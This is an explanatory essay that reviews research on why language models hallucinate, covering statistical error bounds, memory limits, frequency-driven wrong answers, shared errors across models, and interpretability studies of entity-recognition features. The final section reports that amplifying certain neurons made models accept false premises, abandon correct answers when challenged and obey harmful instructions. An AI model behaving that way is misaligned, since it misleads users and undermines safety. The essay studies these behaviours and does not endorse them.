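Kalai and colleagues also prove that the error rate need not be much higher than this. They describe a program that memorises every answer in its training data. When asked about a person it has no data on, it declines as often as the training text would and otherwise picks a date at random. The program is perfectly calibrated, and with enough data its error rate is very close to the singleton rate. It makes no mistakes on the facts that appear once, because it has memorised them. All its errors concern people who don't appear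 at all, and the singleton rate only estimates how common such people are.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, so one would expect a base model to give a false date for about 20 per cent of birthday questions.

The 1,000 must refer to statements, not people. If there were 1,000 people, with 200 appearing once and 800 appearing five times each, there would be 4,200 statements and the singleton rate would be 4.8 per cent.

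With 364 possible wrong dates per person, the first correction term is only 0.55 percentage points, but the second is about 240 percentage points when $N$ is 1,000. This pushes the formal bound below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The table shows how much data is needed for the guarantee to approach 20 per cent.

| Birthday statements in the training text | Correction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate, if $\delta$ is zero |
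|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

Twenty per cent is still a sensible estimate for the small example. Averaged over many training sets of the same size, Turing's estimate differs from the true value by at most $1/N$, which is a tenth of a percentage point here, but this bound is not guaranteed to hold for any particular set.

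The estimate also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. Users who mostly ask about obscure people will see more errors. It assumes that every date is equally likely, that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's, and that each date can be written only one way.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied empirically how singletons, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They considered treating the bound as an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied widely with the type of model, its size and the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative. This variation is a reason not to read a singleton rate of 20 per cent as a forecast of a 20 per cent error rate in a real system.

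Kalai and Vempala also conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent titles of articles and books, because these titles usually appear several times, on authors' websites and in indexes as well as in other people's references. The same is true of arithmetic, which follows rules. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, which suggests that limited model capacity may be one cause.

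### What the rate leaves open

The bound concerns how often errors occur and doesn't determine which false answer appears. The memorising program's errors, for example, are confabulations scattered over many wrong dates. Calibration encourages this scatter, because a model that settled on one wrong date would be poorly calibrated, with a large $\delta$. But the scatter is even across the calendar only because the theorem assumes that all dates are equally likely, an assumption that doesn't hold for real names, places and titles.

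The result also applies only to base models. Where the judging task is hard, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated, so post-training can reduce errors by giving up calibration. For example, it can make the model say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Whether post-training does this depends on what developers reward.

Kalai and colleagues deny that the errors come from predicting one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, and people also produce one word at a time. Their proof uses only the fact that the model fits the distribution of its training text, so it would also apply to a model that produced whole documents at once. They set aside the computational difficulty of finding a good continuation, which could cause more errors.

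Calling these errors "fluency-driven" is misleading if it means that a sentence's opening words lead the model to a false ending. The term is more defensible if fluency means a close fit to ordinary writing. Ordinary writing states birthdays with confidence, and a model that fits it will do so about as often, even for people whose birthdays it has no data on. The model gives a date because it was trained to fit such writing, and those dates are wrong because it lacks the information.

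### Models with limited memory

The memorising program can store every fact it is given. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study what happens when a model doesn't have enough memory to do this. They also make the task easier by counting every claim outside the training data as false. Rejecting an unfamiliar claim is then always right, so a model with enough memory would never make a mistake.

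The model's task is to give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Guo and Li penalise it with the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln \hat{x}$ for a true claim that gets confidence $\hat{x}$ and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ for a false one. They assume that facts are random and very rare among plausible claims. They then prove that the best use of limited memory is to give all facts the same high confidence, give most false claims zero, and give a fraction $q$ of false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory needed per fact, in bits, is

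$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

Similar errors arise when a system stores only a short fingerprint of each fact and accepts any claim whose fingerprint matches a stored one. Every stored fact passes, but so do some false claims, and shorter fingerprints lead to more accidental matches. Computer scientists have long used such data structures, called Bloom filters, to save space.

Suppose a model has to recognise 10,000 real identification numbers among the $10^{13}$ possible numbers of 13 digits. If it stores 10 bits per real number, it accepts one false number in 1,024, or nearly 10 billion in all. With 20 bits it still accepts about 10 million. The model gives these false numbers the same confidence as the real ones, so no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the real ones.

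In Kalai and colleagues' account, a model errs because it has never encountered the fact and its calibration leads it to answer anyway, whereas Guo and Li's model errs even though it has encountered every fact and can reject anything unfamiliar. Its errors should also be more stable. A fixed memory that makes a false claim look like a fact will normally do so each time the claim comes up, although nobody could predict this from the claim's content.

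Guo and Li conclude that the best strategy is to hallucinate instead of forgetting or abstaining. This conclusion depends heavily on the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the model's confidence in a true claim approaches zero. In their version with yes-or-no decisions, forgetting helps a great deal. By their formula, a model with 10 bits per fact can accept as few as about one false claim in 4 million if it may reject half of all true claims, compared with one in 1,024 if it must accept them all. A user willing to tolerate more refusals could therefore get far fewer false answers from a model with the same memory.

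The researchers tested the theory by training small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings received the same high confidence as true ones, and the networks' outputs implied about 12 per cent more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When training put little weight on recognising true strings, the confidence values spread out, which the theory does not predict. They also trained an existing language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on made-up identification numbers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Its implied memory was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. In all these tests the models judged strings instead of writing answers, so the results support the theory of memory more strongly than they support any claim about how often chatbots hallucinate for this reason.

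### Whether rarer facts have higher error rates in practice

Both accounts give reasons to expect more errors on rare facts, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned ones, such as Einstein's birthday. Exact figures are harder to find. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, report that GPT-4's factual precision is above 90 per cent for very popular people and below 40 per cent for obscure ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the figures are unreliable because the survey's text defines obscure people as those with fewer than 10 Wikipedia page views a day, while the caption of its graph puts the limit at 100.

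Page views are also an imperfect substitute for frequency in training data, because they measure how often people look somebody up, not how often texts mention them. A better test of the singleton bound would count mentions in the training text itself. It would also have to check the bound's distinctive prediction, that a base model's error rate on a type of arbitrary fact should be at least about as high as the share of such facts that appear once in that text. Showing that accuracy falls for rare facts would not be enough, since almost any theory of learning predicts that.

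### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no training method can ever eliminate hallucination. They use Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They list all the models in some class, including each model at every stage of its training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2$ and so on, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. They then define the right answer to $s_0$ as something other than $h_0$'s answer, the right answer to $s_1$ as something other than $h_1$'s, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. If the right answer to each $s_i$ has to differ from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

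The proof is valid, but it defines the right answers by reference to the models' answers. Nothing in it suggests that birthdays or book titles behave like this. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples of tasks too hard for a given class of models, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes over a million entries when $n$ is 20. A model whose computing time grows too slowly with $n$ must eventually fail. These failures are predictable too, but they have little to do with recalling facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't cover errors on problems within a model's computational abilities.

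The paper also concedes much of what critics say about abstention, since a model may say "I don't know" any number of times before it answers a question. The theorem concerns what happens once the model answers something outside its training data. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that get information from a database or a search engine, because these have a source besides training examples.

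Mohsin and colleagues restate the claim in a stronger form and conclude from the infinite number of failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Their proof that each model fails infinitely often is flawed. It picks the model that should fail on question $k$ with the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so it guarantees only one failure per model. Xu and colleagues' construction avoids this problem, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow, because a model could fail on infinitely many questions that almost never come up.

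Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) build their reply on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose the first question on a list comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, and a model fails on every question after the twentieth. It fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about once in a million tries. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with suitable training, enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. They conclude that developers should blame practical failures on the data or the algorithm rather than on a theorem about computability.

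This answers the diagonal argument, but "enough good data" may be more than anyone will ever have. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or facts, so their result can't show that a realistic amount is enough. Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training data from the true distribution, and the errors in their setting arise because the data are finite. Suzuki and colleagues set this bound aside, inaccurately describing it as a case where the training data and the real world follow different distributions.

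For a fixed set of facts, the chance that the next question concerns a fact missing from the training data approaches zero as the data grow. The singleton rate, which is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the data, falls with it. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data this fraction stays constant even in larger datasets. Collecting more text may therefore reduce errors about rare facts very slowly. A model could avoid many of these errors without new data by declining to answer questions about unfamiliar people.

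## How common wording and associations shape the content of false answers

The singleton rate estimates how often a base model will be wrong about arbitrary facts, but not what it will write instead. One proposal is that false answers tend to resemble what is common in text, such as a familiar sentence, a round number or the name that usually goes with a topic. If this is right, someone familiar with ordinary text should sometimes be able to predict the wrong answer.

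### Decoding messages into more ordinary English

The most direct test uses tasks in which probability should not matter. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave eleven tasks to five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0). Most of the tasks can be solved by following a simple procedure. One task is to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The rot-13 cipher shifts letters 13 places, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Moving every letter back 13 places decodes the message, whatever it is about.

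The researchers used three sets of messages. The first was 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they had a language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which produced sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set. They used GPT-2, an older model, to check that the decoded messages differed in probability between the sets while the coded versions were about equally improbable.

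GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. The table shows its accuracy on this and three similar tasks. The figures for Pig Latin, a word game that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", come from the researchers' longer preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023).

| Task | Answer is an ordinary sentence | Answer is a shuffled sentence |
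|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

All of this was at a temperature of zero, so chance in the sampling can't explain the differences. McCoy and colleagues explain them with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an output into two factors:

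$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor is how well the coded text fits a candidate message, and the second is how common that message is as a piece of text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong message and the second would make no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates remain and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so.

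This explanation also predicts particular wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues tested this by changing one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with almost the same spelling. In one sentence, people's names were "chanted" instead of "changed" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". It also decoded "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer.

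Suppose, for illustration, that the model's reading of the cipher favours "chanted" over "changed" by 4 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence. Combining these gives odds of 50 to 4 in favour of "changed", so the wrong word has a probability of about 93 per cent.

This experiment is better evidence of a lean than the accuracy figures, because the researchers chose the expected wrong answer before running the model. It also concerns hallucination in the usual sense, although the task looks artificial. A reader who can't decode the message gets a fluent English sentence that the message doesn't support. (The same tendency is useful when it corrects a typing error.)

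GPT-4's answers had little to do with the message when it was given ciphers it handled badly. It decoded one sentence, about a professor who founded a university and a newspaper, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. That cipher shifted each letter by ten places. It decoded another message as the sentence about a quick brown fox that uses every letter of the alphabet. This fits the explanation, since a model that gets almost no information from the cipher can rely only on how common a text is.

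But not all of the errors produce more common wording. GPT-4 decoded "decision" as the much rarer "decryption" in one message and replaced a city council with a code breaker in another. McCoy and colleagues point out that the instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding, which made related words more likely in the answer. The model therefore favors words that are probable given the whole prompt, so word frequency alone won't always predict which wrong word it produces.

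A similar effect occurs with numbers. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, the numbers people write most often. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often a number appears in web text and 0.70 with the number's size. Frequency predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3. In a related test, GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30.

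Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages in which each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76 per cent with a shift of three, but only 2 per cent with a shift of two. A shift of two is rarer in text but no harder to undo. The other two are more common because a shift of one is the obvious example for explaining ciphers and Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

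GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. With numbers, where both orders are mentioned at similar rates, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending. If sorting backwards were hard in itself, the scores for numbers should have shown a similar gap.

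### Whether reasoning removes the effect

These models had to answer straight away. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained to write out intermediate reasoning first, which might help it apply the rule letter by letter. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested it on four of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, but on all four its accuracy was still higher when the right answer was probable text. For shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

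The model also wrote more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable, which suggests these cases were harder for it even when it got them right. The frequency of the task mattered less than before. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 per cent. Differences between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter i.

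McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons the effect could persist even when a model reasons. The reasoning is also generated text, so the effect can influence each step. And a model that compares several lines of reasoning may choose the one that ends in a more plausible answer. The researchers suggest adding components that don't use probabilities, such as a module that runs computer code. A chatbot that decodes the message with a short program avoids the problem.

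Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, found something similar with different ciphers and 18 models. Each model was shown three messages with their coded versions and had to work out the rule and decode a fourth. The models often replaced a word in the message with a synonym, which suggests that they decoded part of the text and filled in the rest from context. To test this, the researchers added noise to the 40 messages that were most predictable to another language model. Accuracy fell from 59 to 25 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24 to 6 per cent for o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

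Noise may also make a message harder to decode for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues' design isolates the effect better by keeping the replacement words the same length. The synonyms in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy, because careless decoding would produce misspelt words much more often than words with the right meaning.

All these systems are now about two years old, and newer ones may decode such messages easily. More recently, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 96 per cent on standard probability exercises and 59 per cent on problems with counterintuitive answers. The paper argues that the wording of the counterintuitive problems triggers familiar strategies and superficial associations that lead to wrong answers. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally more robust. The gap in accuracy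 alone can't show that the wording is the cause, because counterintuitive problems may just be harder. Stronger evidence would be wrong answers that are correct for the familiar problem the puzzle resembles.

### When a common association crowds out a rarer one

Frequent associations can also cause factual errors by suppressing rarer ones that the model encountered in training. Researchers call this "knowledge overshadowing." Cossio describes it as some parts of a prompt dominating the model's attention at the expense of others, partly because the training data are unbalanced.

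Suppose a museum's press releases cover 100 exhibitions. Adams curated 99 of them, and Baker curated the only one held at night. A user asks a model who curated the night exhibition. Most of the words in the question, such as "museum", "curated" and "exhibition", nearly always appeared alongside Adams, and only "night" points to Baker.

Before taking the word "night" into account, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of Adams. "Night" never appeared with Adams, so it should settle the answer as Baker. But suppose the model has learned only that "night" is 20 times as likely with Baker as with Adams. The odds are still 99 to 20 in favour of Adams, and the model gives the wrong name a probability of 83 per cent. The press releases contained no error, and the model had encountered the right answer. Someone who knew how much more often the releases named Adams than Baker could have predicted that the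 model might answer wrongly, and which name it would give.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) proposes that the rate of such errors follows a log-linear law. In a law of this kind, the rate rises by a fixed amount each time some quantity is multiplied by a fixed factor. If the quantity is $P$, the number of times the common association appears for each appearance of the rare one, the law has the form

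$$R = a + b \log_{10} P$$

where $R$ is the error rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that have to be measured for each setting. Suppose the error rate is 20 per cent when $P$ is 10, and $b$ is 15 percentage points. The rate is then 35 per cent when $P$ is 100 and 50 per cent when $P$ is 1,000. Doubling the number of texts about the rare association halves $P$, which lowers the rate by about 4.5 points. (These numbers are invented to show how such a law works.) No law of this form can hold for every value of $P$, because an error rate can't go below zero or above 100 per cent.

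The paper also reports that overshadowing increases with model size. It attributes this to larger models compressing what they learn more strongly, so that less frequent knowledge merges into the representation of more popular knowledge and loses its distinct meaning. This is surprising because one would expect a larger model to have more room for exceptions. Larger models also tend to recall more facts overall. Both findings can be true if a larger model fails on fewer questions but more often substitutes a popular answer when a rare association competes with a frequent one.

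To test the law, the researchers trained existing models of between 160 million and 13 billion parameters on invented facts, in tasks involving times, places, gender, negation and logical reasoning, among other things. Using invented facts let them control how often each association appeared and kept earlier training from interfering. It also limits how far the results apply to chatbots, because in real training text a fact competes with many others at once, and nobody outside the company that built the model can count them. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that imbalance causes errors than that a formula can predict a chatbot's error rate.

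*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), describes a similar bias that favors some cultures over others. Models answering prompts in Arabic have suggested ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where an Arabic food, drink or name would have been appropriate. These suggestions aren't false statements, so they are evidence of the bias's direction more than of hallucination. If the same bias affects answers to factual questions, errors about less documented places should tend to make those places look more like well-documented ones.

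### Popular misconceptions and invented references

Overshadowing can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true. Other errors repeat falsehoods that people have often written. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who published the TruthfulQA questions in 2021, called these imitative falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues' proof does not cover them because it assumes error-free training text.

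An imitative falsehood is the clearest case of a predictable false answer, because anyone who knows the misconception can predict the error before asking the question. It should also be stable, since the false answer may be more common in text than the true one. Ganesh and colleagues found that most TruthfulQA errors were stable, which fits this expectation. But a wrong answer to a question about a misconception isn't always an imitation of it. To show imitation, a researcher has to check that the model gives the popular false answer more often than other plausible false ones.

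An invented reference is a different kind of imitation, because its parts appear in the training text but the whole reference does not. A reference has a fixed form, with places for authors, a year, a title and a journal, and a model can fill each place with something that often occurs there. It may cite a nonexistent article by combining a real researcher's name, a real journal in her field and a title made of the field's usual terms, each of which is probable given the others.

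The false dissertation titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai have the same structure, with a predictable subject but unpredictable wording. This makes such inventions hard to spot. The author and journal in a false reference can both exist, so a reader has to look up the whole reference rather than check each part separately.

### Wrong answers that several models share

Companies train their models on much of the same public text. If common text shapes false answers, models from different companies should often make the same mistakes. Researchers can test this by taking questions that two models both get wrong and checking how often the wrong answers match.

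A comparison of this kind needs a baseline for agreement by chance. If two models both answer a four-option question wrongly and each picks one of the three wrong options at random, they agree a third of the time. If one wrong option looks more attractive, and each model independently picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time, they agree 44 per cent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2$). Agreement above a third may therefore simply mean that the person who wrote the question included one convincing wrong option. A shared preference for the first option on a list would also raise agreement.

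Faulty answer keys can have a much larger effect. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on five questions. Two excellent models both answer those five correctly, and each makes five independent mistakes on the other 95. On average, both models will be marked wrong on about 5.3 questions, and they will give the same answer on about 97 per cent of these, almost entirely because of the key. The problem gets worse as models improve, because faulty questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Researchers need to recheck the questions on which the models agree with each other but not with the key before treating shared errors as a sign of shared training.

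Tasks without a list of options avoid some of these problems. A decoded message has one verifiable answer, and there is no first option to prefer. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, every model had a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13 places, the most common shift in web text, except Gemini 1.0, which got almost nothing right at any shift. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at 13. These results show that models from different companies do better on the same cases, but not that they give the same wrong answers when they fail.

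The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented come closer to showing that. Randomly chosen names would almost never match across all five models, but chance is too weak a baseline because the models had the same prompts and programmers usually name a package after what it does. A person asked to guess a name for a given task might well have come up with some of the same ones. Researchers could separate the effect of shared training from that of shared prompts by asking programmers to guess the names and counting how many of the 104 they produced.

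A second model is a poor check on the first if both tend to give the same false answers, so for catching those answers, the overlap matters more than its cause. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* suggests that wrong arguments written by models may be especially persuasive to other models, probably because they resemble correct answers in wording and structure. A second model that reads the first one's answer may therefore be a worse check than one that answers the question independently.

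### What a model writes when it runs out of facts

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, ask whether the type of failure is predictable. They study three things a model may do when it lacks the knowledge to continue: repeat an earlier sequence, write degenerate text (a monotonous pattern with small variations), or hallucinate. They call these fallback behaviours and treat them as responses to the same uncertainty.

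The researchers created uncertainty by writing 95 list questions and requesting more answers than exist. One prompt starts a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, for the model to complete. The researchers marked each item as correct, false or a repetition of an earlier one. They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly with greedy decoding.

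Small models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. The same shift occurred during the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, which mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens and gave more correct answers and more false ones with further training. Training to follow instructions had the same effect on most models. The largest Llama 3 model was an exception, because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

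In another test, the researchers replaced the subjects of 100 questions with made-up names, so that no answer could be right. One prompt asked for 25 manga by Haru Tanemura. The share of invented answers rose from about 15 per cent in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones, while repetitions became less frequent.

Ivgi and colleagues also report that as a list gets longer and the model runs out of correct items, its output shifts to hallucinations, then to degenerate text and finally to repetition. Part of this order results from how they counted. The first item on a list can't be a repetition, and a model that has already listed the plausible colours has few new ones left to produce. The differences between small and large models are more informative, since all the models were given the same lists and scored by the same rules.

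The prompts also strongly encourage failure because they provide 25 numbered places for answers. The researchers tried leaving out the number and showing the models examples of declining to continue, but the models still hallucinated. Random sampling reduced the repetitions but increased the hallucinations, replacing a failure that any reader would notice with one that looks like an answer. In this case, randomness did more than add noise to a correct answer.

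These were open models of modest ability, so the results don't show how often a current chatbot invents items on a list. They do suggest why false answers became harder to notice as models improved. A weak model repeats what has just appeared, which is the simplest kind of plausible continuation, while a stronger model can produce something new that fits the topic and format.

### When only the format is left to imitate

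Each predictable false answer so far has been something that text makes more probable than the truth, such as a more common word, a dominant name or a popular belief. Arbitrary facts often have no such alternative. Ordinary writing doesn't favour one false birthday for an obscure person over another, so a model that lacks the date may have only the format to imitate.

In a birthday test in McCoy and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4 gave Jacques Hanegraaf's date of birth as 16 November 1960. He was born on 14 December 1960, so the answer had the right format and year but the wrong day and month. A single answer can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if other information about a person narrows down the year and nothing narrows down the day. Most of the errors in the test were about people rarely mentioned in web text, as the counting arguments predict.

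When a model gets a date wrong, it might be slightly more likely to give a common date. A researcher could test this by collecting thousands of wrong dates and comparing their distribution with how often each date appears in text. Even a strong bias would barely help anyone predict a particular error. If a model wrote 1 January ten times as often as any other date, guessing 1 January would still be right less than 3 per cent of the time.

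## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

A model that doesn't know someone's date of birth can make one up or decline to answer. Several research groups have tried to find out why it does one rather than the other by measuring, and sometimes changing, the numbers it computes as it responds.

### How researchers read and change a model's activity

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and updates this list in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between tokens, for instance from a person's name to the end of a question about her. The other part works on each token separately and contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation.

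Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers often train a second program, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. These labels are interpretations and may miss part of what a feature does.

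A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input and learns from labelled examples to predict a property such as whether an answer is wrong. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

A probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers change the activity while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. With features, this usually means adding the feature's direction $d$ to the internal state $x$:

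$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down. A very large $\alpha$ can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so these experiments are better at showing what a feature can do than what it usually does.

### One known name and one unknown name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, it continued with pickleball, but when a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

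In the chat, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport. A second group, which the researchers call "can't answer" features, pushes it towards an apology. Features that respond to the chat format activate this second group by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. Nothing about the name Batkin suppresses the group, so the model apologizes. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic described declining by default as counter-intuitive.

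Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

A false answer can result when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the well-known deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper in the field that he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active here, though more weakly. For Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, none of them was active and the model declined to answer. The researchers then turned the "known" features up or down in all four cases.

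| Name in the question | Usual answer | Change to the "known" features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Up | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Basketball (right) | Down | Sometimes a word suggesting doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Josh Batson | Declines | Up | An invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Down | Eventually declines |

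Changing the same group of features moves the model between answering and declining in a predictable direction, which is hard to reconcile with purely random error. The circuit explains why the model answers the question about Karpathy instead of declining. The title it gives probably comes from his association with deep learning, and the researchers regard it as a plausible guess once the model is already answering.

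There is much less evidence that this circuit causes hallucinations in general. The researchers trace only one naturally occurring hallucination in detail, the Karpathy answer. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. They also needed strong interventions to change the answers, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. To estimate how common this cause is, someone would have to collect several hundred false answers and count how many occur with the "known" features active.

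### Similar features in smaller models

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then searched for features active almost exclusively on one of these groups, across all four types of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "20 Angry Men".

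Researchers tested how the "known" and "unknown" features affected refusals on 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Removing the model's ability to represent the "unknown" feature reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers counted refusals rather than false answers, but the model had already failed every question about these entities, so most of the additional answers were probably false.

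The "unknown" feature also affects recall. Some attention components in later layers normally carry facts from an entity's name to the end of the question. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, these components gave the name less weight, even when the entity was well known. If the feature activated by mistake, the model might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it had learned.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. They take this as evidence that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising entities. Batkin's case fits this, because Claude guessed a sport outside the chat format but declined inside it. The agreement between model families makes a one-off artefact less likely, although the "unknown" feature was enough to cause refusals in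 Gemma and the corresponding features in Claude were not.

### Hallucination neurons and compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict false answers in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To keep chance out of the comparison, they sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the internal state while the model wrote the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They then used a classifier that was penalised for relying on many neurons. It selected fewer than one in a thousand neurons, which they call H-Neurons.

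Using only these neurons, the classifier identified false answers to new trivia questions with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. Its accuracy on biomedical questions was 66 to 76 per cent, without any training on them. On questions about things that don't exist, its accuracy was 72 to 97 per cent for five models but 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which is below both chance and the result for random neurons in that model. This contradicts the paper's claim of an improvement over random neurons in every setting.

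The researchers then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a question's false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by only about seven to nine points. Compliance sometimes fell as the factor increased.

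Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying requests ahead of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it. This would explain why one intervention affects four behaviours. But amplifying these neurons may also damage a model's recall and make it more dependent on the prompt, which could produce at least the first three effects. The test with misleading passages is also ambiguous, because a user who supplies a passage often wants the model to follow it.

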